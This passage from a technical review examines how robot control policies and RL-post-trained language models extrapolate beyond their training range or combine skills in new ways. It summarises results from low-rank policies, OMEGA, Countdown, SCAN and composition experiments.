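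The second requirement limits how far the method can extrapolate. Training values from 0 to 10 differ by at most 10, so even from an anchor of 10 the method cannot go past 20. Netanyahu and colleagues found the same limit in experiments on simple functions, where predictions stayed accurate only to about one width of the training range beyond its edge.

They also prove that when these conditions hold and the training error is small enough, the squared error on test points is at most the squared error in training multiplied by

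κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

Here κ is larger when training covers the anchors and differences less evenly, M is the largest value the function takes, and σ is small when some of the products barely appear in the training data. Their definitions imply that κ is at least 3 and M is at least σ, so the multiplier is at least 9 × 65 = 585. The theorem therefore guarantees that a perfect fit in training extends to the test, but its bound is too loose to tell us much about how accurate an ordinary, imperfect fit will be.

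On simple functions, the method extrapolated repeating patterns well, including one whose height grew with each repetition. It did much worse on a polynomial of degree 8. Expanding that polynomial in the same way as x² gives at most nine products, fewer than many networks could represent, so the polynomial arguably meets the low-rank condition in theory. The method probably did worse because small errors in so many products grow quickly outside the training range.

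### Robots that imitate an expert

Netanyahu and colleagues then trained policies for four simulated robot tasks. A robot arm reached for a goal or pushed an object to one, a robotic hand carried a ball to a target, and a slider struck a ball so that it rolled to a fixed spot. In the first three tasks, the training goals were on one side of the workspace and the test goals on the other. In the slider task, the ball's mass was between 60 and 130 in training and between 5 and 15 in testing. The table gives the average final error. The third column of errors is for a network that also received an anchor and a difference but could combine them in any way.

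| Task | Expert | Standard network | Anchor and difference, free combination | Anchor and difference, low rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Push | 0.012 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Slider | 0.105 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Hand | 0.035 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

The improvement came from the restriction to a low-rank rule, which ruled out most of the ways to fit the training data. Rewriting the input as an anchor and a difference was not enough without it. On the reaching task, a plain linear model also scored 0.007, so the much simpler assumption of a straight line worked just as well there.

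No test value was further from the training range than the width of that range, and the method should work at such distances. Its advantage also depended on other design choices. When every network began with a layer of sine functions, the low-rank method was still the best on pushing but not on the slider or hand tasks. These policies also learned by copying expert demonstrations, whereas a reinforcement learning agent would have to discover good actions before it could learn how they change from task to task.

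Later work has moved closer to reinforcement learning. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) applies the method to agents that learn from recorded experience and treats it as a special case of recombining known parts. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) extends the idea to whole tasks.

### Extrapolating from camera images

The original method needs a description of the task in which subtraction makes sense. Subtracting one goal position from another gives a useful direction and distance, but subtracting the pixels of two photographs usually doesn't. The method also predicts a single action, so if experts sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, it may average the two and drive straight into the obstacle.

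Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Bilinear Flow Policy*. Their policy uses a network pretrained on other data to turn camera images into shorter lists of numbers, then subtracts those lists. It also learns which training examples make good anchors, and it produces a distribution of actions instead of an average. They tested it on five simulated manipulation tasks with goals outside the training range, and on two real-robot tasks, moving a mug and inserting a pipette. These are the average success rates on unseen goals.

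| Policy | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard imitation policy | 30% | 18% |
| Method of Netanyahu and colleagues | 58% | 39% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 79% | 50% |

In simulation, the new policy succeeded 97% of the time on goals within the training range, but its success rate was still 18 points lower on goals outside that range. Much of its success depended on how it represented the images. In a separate comparison, it reached 76% on unseen goals with a pretrained image network, but only 45% with one trained from scratch on the demonstrations.

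Another comparison by Jung and colleagues illustrates why a good fit in training can be uninformative about extrapolation. When they replaced the main network with a transformer, which is more powerful, the standard policy's success on unseen goals fell from 30% to 20%, while the low-rank policy's rose from 59% to 69%. All of these versions succeeded at least 94% of the time inside the training range. The transformer could fit the demonstrations in more ways, and without the low-rank restriction nothing favoured the ways that extrapolate.

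For the same reason, errors on held-out data from inside the training range did not reliably predict the standard policy's errors outside it, but they did for the low-rank policy. When Jung and colleagues ranked saved versions of each policy by how accurately they predicted the expert's actions on unseen goals, the 20% with the highest in-range errors placed about 48 percentile points worse than the 20% with the lowest. Errors also tended to be larger when the difference between a test case and its anchor was unlike the differences seen in training. A user could check both the in-range errors and this difference before letting the robot attempt a new goal.

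### When similar environments are still too hard

The examples so far concern functions that a network fits to known answers. Reinforcement learning adds the cost of finding good behaviour in the first place, and this can be prohibitive even when environments are very similar. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, considered environments with the same states and actions. If an episode has H steps, and if the rewards for any action differ by at most ξᵣ between two environments and the transition probabilities by at most ξₜ, then any policy's total reward differs by at most

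ξᵣH + ξₜH

When total reward is between 0 and 1 and both differences are far smaller than 1/H, where H is the number of steps, generalisation is trivial because a policy that is good in one environment is good in all of them. For example, if rewards differ by 0.0001 per step over 100 steps, the total can differ by at most 0.01.

Once the differences are around 1/H, the problem can become intractable. Malik and colleagues constructed a family of environments with identical, predictable transitions and slightly different rewards. One policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment, each environment is easy to solve alone, and an algorithm may test any action in any state. It still needs on the order of min(Aᴴ, 2ᵈ) tests to find a policy that comes within 0.25 of the best simple policy on average, where A is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a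 state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and 50 features, that is about 10¹⁵ tests.

In a forked corridor, for example, the left branch leads to a room with two doors, and the prize is behind the first door in half of the environments and behind the second in the rest. The right branch leads to a prize that is the same in every environment. An agent that solves each environment separately finds that both branches lead to a full reward, so it cannot tell from those solutions that only turning right works for a single policy across all of them. In Malik and colleagues' construction, the shared solution is one path among Aᴴ, and an agent cannot identify it by solving environments one at a time.

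They fix this with a stricter condition that one policy must be nearly optimal from every state, not just from the start. This excludes the room on the left, where no single choice of door is best in all environments. If the environments also share predictable transitions, a simple algorithm works. At each step, it samples several environments, estimates the best total reward that could follow each action in each of them, and takes the action with the highest average. The number of tests it needs grows only polynomially with the number of steps and actions.

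Malik and colleagues' results rule out any general guarantee based only on the environments being close and sharing a good policy. Irpan and Song's requirement that some policy be optimal in every task makes a benchmark fair, but doesn't by itself make it solvable in a reasonable time. Malik and colleagues' results describe the worst case, however, and real families of tasks may be far easier. They also don't show that values beyond the training range are harder than new combinations, because the training and test environments are drawn from one distribution.

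The same limit applies to meta-reinforcement learning. An agent may need an exponential number of tests during its earlier training to solve a new environment from this family substantially faster than it would from scratch.

Hidden-parameter MDPs allow a more hopeful result, but under a much stronger assumption. Fu and colleagues prove that an agent that learns a model of the environment loses at most

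ε × [ K_R/(1 − γ) + γL_R K_T/((1 − γ)(1 − γL_T)) ]

in return when it misjudges the hidden parameters by ε. K_R and K_T measure how sharply rewards and next states change with the hidden parameters, and L_R and L_T how sharply they change with the current state. The formula requires γL_T to be below 1. If all four are 1 and γ is 0.9, the bracket equals 10 + 90 = 100, so an error of 0.01 in the parameters costs at most 1 unit of return.

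The loss is proportional to the error, with no sudden failure at the edge of the training range. But Fu and colleagues assume that the learned model is accurate for every value of the hidden parameters, including values the agent has never encountered, and training within a limited range cannot ensure this. If an agent correctly infers that a slope is unusually steep but mispredicts how it will run there, the formula does not limit its loss.

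### Physics, symmetry and simple dynamics

Extrapolation has the firmest basis when the researcher knows the right physical equations. In 2025, Pascoa and colleagues used such equations to transfer a policy exactly to a heavier, longer pendulum. No amount of training within the original range could guarantee an exact transfer.

Researchers can also build in only the curved part of a rule and let the network learn the rest. Gravity, for example, weakens with the square of distance. A ReLU network that receives raw distances has to learn this curve and will continue it wrongly beyond the training range, but a network that receives the inverse square only has to learn a straight line. Xu and colleagues tested this approach with graph neural networks, which pass information between connected objects. With suitable built-in curves and varied enough training data, the networks predicted well on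 unseen cases in three tasks, including the motion of bodies under gravity and finding shortest paths. The tasks involved prediction rather than control, and the approach requires either expert knowledge or a long search for the right structure.

A symmetry is a weaker kind of knowledge. If turning an object should turn the robot's grip with it, a network with this rule built in will handle angles it has never seen. Netanyahu and colleagues compared such a network with others at predicting where to grasp an object. They trained the networks on angles from 0° to 216° and sizes from 0.7 to 1.3, then tested them on angles from 216° to 360° and sizes from 1.3 to 1.6. These are the average errors.

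| Test | Rotation built in | Standard network | Linear model | Low-rank method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, new angles | 0.009 | 0.066 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Mug, new sizes | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Teapot, new angles | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Teapot, new sizes | 0.093 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The network with built-in rotation handled new angles far better than the standard network did, but it handled new sizes far worse. Its built-in symmetry covered rotating and moving an object but not enlarging it. The linear model did well on everything, probably because the researchers had already reduced each object to 12 numbers that change in a simple way.

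A learned rule can also do better than a built-in one. In Jung and colleagues' simulations, their policy with a learned low-rank rule outperformed a policy with a built-in geometric symmetry that they had tuned for the tasks. The symmetry described only part of how the right action changes with the goal, whereas the low-rank rule could capture other regularities in the demonstrations.

Assuming that the dynamics are simple is more general, because the researcher does not have to specify the simple rule. *Learning Parsimonious Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Saanum and Schulz, 2022) trains an agent to represent its position as a list of numbers, which each action changes by one of a few rotations or shifts. A penalty discourages the agent from representing the same action by different changes in different places. If "right" produces the same shift everywhere the agent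 has been, it will probably do so in places the agent hasn't explored.

Agents with this representation learned and planned better than those with the alternatives in three small grid worlds. The penalty itself helped with planning in all three, but in the four-room world the agent learned its policy slightly better without it. Walls may be the reason, since moving right has no effect when a wall blocks the way. Saanum and Schulz did not test the agent on a larger grid or with any parameter beyond its training range, so the experiments support the idea only indirectly.

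Simple dynamics should matter most to agents that plan, because small errors grow when a model predicts from its own predictions. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) makes a mathematical case for layers that multiply their inputs. Under idealised training, such layers can recover the rule that generates each step, and predicting k steps ahead then only requires raising the rule's scaling factors to the power k. A ReLU network instead approximates the rule with a different linear piece in each region, and the mismatches between the pieces compound with each step.

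## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning show the same pattern?

Language models show part of the pattern. Their accuracy usually falls as problems grow beyond the sizes they practised in reinforcement learning, much as a robot's return often falls beyond its training range. They can often combine skills in new ways if they have practised combining other skills, but usually can't if they have practised each skill only on its own. Most of the evidence comes from testing models with at most 32 billion parameters on a few tasks, so the scores below are not the limit of what current AI can do.

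### Skills as factors, size as range

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the question is the starting state, each token is an action, and the reward usually comes at the end, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Several of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model samples a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage

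Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that question. Suppose a model samples eight answers per question and solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. Fewer than 1% of its groups will then contain a correct answer.

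In these tests, the skills are the factors, and the number of steps is the value that can go beyond the training range. Weak and strong generalisation overlap more than in control tasks. For example, if training stopped at chains of two skills, a chain of five is both longer than any chain in training and a new combination of skills.

Researchers also rarely know whether a "held-out" combination appeared in the enormous amount of text used to pretrain a language model. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from invented tasks, or from small models trained from scratch. Many papers also report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but not pass@128, the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

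### Harder problems and new combinations in OMEGA

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built 40 generators of mathematics problems with graded levels of difficulty, and used them for three tests.

- In the exploratory test, the model trains on levels 1 and 2 of a problem type and then faces higher levels. It might count rectangles in an octagon during training and in a dodecagon during the test.
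- In the compositional test, it trains on two skills separately and then needs both. After finding common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, for example, it has to find the common factor of two polynomials.
- In the transformative test, the problems look familiar but the practised method fails or takes far too long.

The exploratory test goes beyond the training range, and the compositional test comes close to testing a new combination. The transformative test matches none of the four kinds of test because it involves a new method rather than a new setting.

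Sun and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 problems at a time. In the exploratory test, accuracy on one type of logic puzzle rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and by 53 at the harder ones. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels and 8 at the harder ones. In the compositional test, the model often improved greatly on the separate skills, by nearly 70 points on rotating polygons, but improved little or not at all on most problems that combined two skills. The two largest gains on combined problems were 7.5 and 15 points.

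Accuracy on the transformative problems stayed near zero in most cases. On one type, finding the rank of a matrix, the model solved 70% of the problems before training, and training lowered this by 30 percentage points. Practising the usual method had apparently made the model less likely to try another.

Overall, harder problems of a known type therefore improved more than new combinations did. This is limited evidence against the order that Kirk and colleagues expected, because the clearest exploratory gains were at level 3, only one level above the training range. When the model trained on levels 1 to 4 of the common-factor problems, its accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%.

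The compositional test was also harder than an ordinary test of weak generalisation. Sun and colleagues chose problems that cannot be solved by applying one skill after the other, and left every problem that needed both skills out of training. OMEGA's training problems therefore contained no information about how common factors and polynomials interact. A robot's training tasks contain at least some information about how friction and gravity interact, because the robot always experiences some of each together.

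Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, without training them further. Their accuracy was near the maximum at low levels and almost zero at the highest. Nobody outside the companies knows which levels the models had trained on, so this was not a clear test of either kind of generalisation. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### Practice in combining skills

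Other experiments suggest that OMEGA's model lacked practice in combining skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a set of functions that transform strings of letters. Their model first learned to predict the output of each function on its own. Reinforcement learning on single functions then improved these predictions, but the model still failed to combine the functions.

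Reinforcement learning on simple compositions, where the output of one function becomes the input of the next, had a much wider effect. The model could then handle pairs of functions it had never practised and chains of more than two functions. It could also combine skills in a different task after learning only that task's separate skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these abilities.

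*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compares two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one trained on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list or a search tree, and the other on whole sequences of operations. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved performance on both single operations and sequences. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. Accuracy on sequences fell as length increased, most sharply when the model had to work through several branches and merge the results.

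The paper also gives a reason why single skills are not enough. If ε is the error rate on single steps in training, the chance of failing a longer task satisfies

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

where C measures how poorly the training steps represent those that occur within the longer task. C is normally at least the number of steps. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the limit is 20% at best. If a deletion right after an insertion produces lists that were rare in single-step training, C is larger and the guarantee is weaker.

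*From Atomic to Composite*, presented by Cheng, Yin and colleagues at the ICLR 2026 conference, used invented biographies to test models on recalling facts from their training, reading new facts in the question, and doing both. Reinforcement learning generalised only when supervised training, which teaches the model to copy worked answers, had first taught both skills. Every training method did well on fresh questions of a familiar kind and on new combinations. On a third level, which the paper calls "zero-shot", reinforcement learning did well and supervised training alone did not. New combinations were therefore easier than the zero-shot test, which fits the predicted order.

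### Both tests on one puzzle

The test most like those in control tasks uses the number puzzle Countdown, in which the player must combine a few given numbers into a target, using each number once. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them separately on larger puzzles and on new combinations.

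Every model had 32 attempts at each of the larger puzzles. The table shows the share of these puzzles that it solved at least once.

| Model size | 3 numbers (trained) | 4 numbers (trained) | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 3 billion | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Success fell steadily beyond the training range, and a larger model helped only a little. The drop could reflect poor generalisation, harder puzzles or both, because there were no models trained specifically on five or six numbers for comparison.

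To test new combinations, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle with the pattern A ÷ B + C, along with all its four-number extensions. Division and addition still occurred in other patterns. Before reinforcement learning, the model could write the missing pattern but very rarely used it in a correct answer. Through training on the remaining puzzles, it learned to use the pattern correctly, first with three numbers and then in the four-number extensions. This is weak generalisation, to a new combination of known operations in puzzles of a familiar size.

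Accuracy depended on the shape of a solution as well as its size. For example, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 requires the model to write "8 ÷" before it has worked out the bracket. When the smallest model gave an answer with division as the main operation and three numbers after it, the answer was right 61% of the time, compared with 88% when there were two numbers on each side. The largest model scored 80% and 91%. A list of factors that included only the operations and the number of steps would not capture this difference.

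### Large gains can go with low scores

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) used older tests from language research. SCAN turns commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into lists of actions, while GeoQuery and CFQ turn questions into database queries. They compared supervised training with GRPO that started from a supervised model. The table gives the percentage of entirely correct answers when GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward.

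| Test | What is new | Llama 8B, supervised | Llama 8B, GRPO | Qwen 7B, supervised | Qwen 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, turn left | combination | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| GeoQuery, template | combination | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| CFQ, third split | combination | 77.4 | 81.5 | 73.7 | 76.5 |
| SCAN, length | greater length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| GeoQuery, length | greater length | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |

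Both models gained most on SCAN's length test, where they also scored lowest. OMEGA appears to reverse the expected order only when we compare gains rather than scores. By score, these language tests follow the order expected in control tasks, with new combinations easier than values beyond the training range.

The gains on SCAN's length test also came mostly from choosing better among answers the model could already produce. In a separate comparison, the supervised model solved 11.0% of questions with one attempt and the GRPO model solved 18.6%, but both solved 23.8% with ten attempts per question.

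Fu and Liu also tried a reward that gave partial credit for the right actions and the right structure. It raised Llama's score on the same test to 23.4% but made little difference elsewhere. With this reward, Llama's answers on that test included 98% of the required actions and matched 92% of the positions in the required structure. Most answers were therefore nearly right, but a single mistake in a long list makes the whole answer wrong.

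### How far beyond the range can practice reach?

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything their 100-million-parameter model had read by training it from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained it with GRPO on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was also right.

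On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11–14 operations, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems with 15–20 operations. The gain at 15–20 operations is strong generalisation, since neither stage of training had included more than 14. The gains reached 42% when the training problems were slightly too hard for the original model, and disappeared when the problems were much too easy or much too hard. This may be because GRPO's formula requires some right answers and some wrong ones.

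Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied the setting of the story, such as a zoo or a school, while keeping the arithmetic the same. When a setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model's skills failed to transfer to it, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used that setting. When it made up 1%, all in two-operation problems, the model learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. Setting is a factor with no natural order, and the results differed sharply between settings the model had never or almost never seen and those it had seen occasionally.

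Larger pretrained models can also solve chains of problems at least one step longer than those used in their reinforcement learning. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Models trained on these pairs were tested on chains of three problems. Average accuracy was 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 78% for one with 30 billion, compared with 40% and 58% for models of the same sizes trained only on the original problems.

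### Why the conclusions differ

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills or only improves an ability it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped substantially when earlier supervised training had included two-part chains, but not at all when the model had learned only the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

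*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar failure on chains of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. After a supervised warm-up on compositions, it was about 40% with all 21 functions and 48% with 11 that keep the string's length unchanged. Further reinforcement learning raised these to about 50% and 61%.

The table compares what each model had practised.

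| Source | Combined examples before reinforcement learning | Practice in reinforcement learning | Result on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | unknown | separate skills | little or no gain in most cases |
| Yuan and colleagues | none | simple compositions | success on new pairs and longer chains |
| *Select and Improve* | none | chains of 3–5 parts | no gain |
| *Select and Improve* | chains of 2 parts | chains of 3–5 parts | large gain |
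| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | none | chains of 4 functions | below 3% |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | supervised warm-up | chains of 4 functions | about 50–61% |

The number of functions combined in each practice problem probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that knows two functions will sometimes combine them correctly by luck, and reinforcement learning can then reward the correct combination. The model will almost never get a chain of four or five functions right by luck, so it receives no useful reward on these problems unless it has already learned to combine functions. On this account, Yuan and colleagues' model succeeded because it started with short chains.

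Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on writing small programs. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability to combine operations but did not extend it to deeper combinations. They report that a handful of supervised examples that the model could not solve by a shortcut was enough to teach this ability, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not teach it.

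Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, reached the opposite conclusion. They pretrained a model only on chains of simple symbol replacements, then rewarded it for correct final answers. After this training, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with many more attempts. Because they knew all the pretraining data, examples hidden in it cannot explain the result. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new combinations in at least some tasks.

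### Policies written and revised as code

A language model can also handle a changed environment by rewriting a policy. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the source code of simulated environments to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra. The agent wrote a program to serve as the policy and improved it using trial episodes. During the test, the program ran without help from the language model.

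The researchers then changed the environment. They ran the old program unaltered, then let the agent revise it once. While revising, the agent could read the old program and the new task's description and source code, but could not run trial episodes. The table gives average success or win rates in per cent.

| Environment | Old program | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 room with moving obstacles (original) | 100 | – |
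| 16 × 16 room | 84 | 100 |
| 6 × 6 room, randomised | 15 | 100 |
| 5 × 5 room, randomised | 19 | 100 |
| Battle of 8 soldiers against 9 (original) | 85 | – |
| 10 against 11 | could not run | 94 |
| 5 against 6 | could not run | 14 |
| 27 against 30 | could not run | 0 |

The old program performed fairly well in a room four times as large. It did much worse in the smaller rooms, but these were also randomised, so size may not have been the cause. In the battles, changing the number of soldiers changed the format of the observations, and the old program could not process them. We therefore can't tell from this failure whether its strategy would have worked.

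The agent receives the rules of the new task but no experience of it, so this kind of revision is neither a zero-shot test nor adaptation in the usual sense. The coding agent can read how the new environment behaves instead of guessing, which avoids the main obstacle to extrapolation, but knowing the rules was still not enough to win the largest battle.

A revision can also damage a program that already works. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues let the soldiers in the original battle see further, the old program won 98% of the time and the revised one 71%. A few trial episodes would probably have exposed the mistake, but the test did not allow any.
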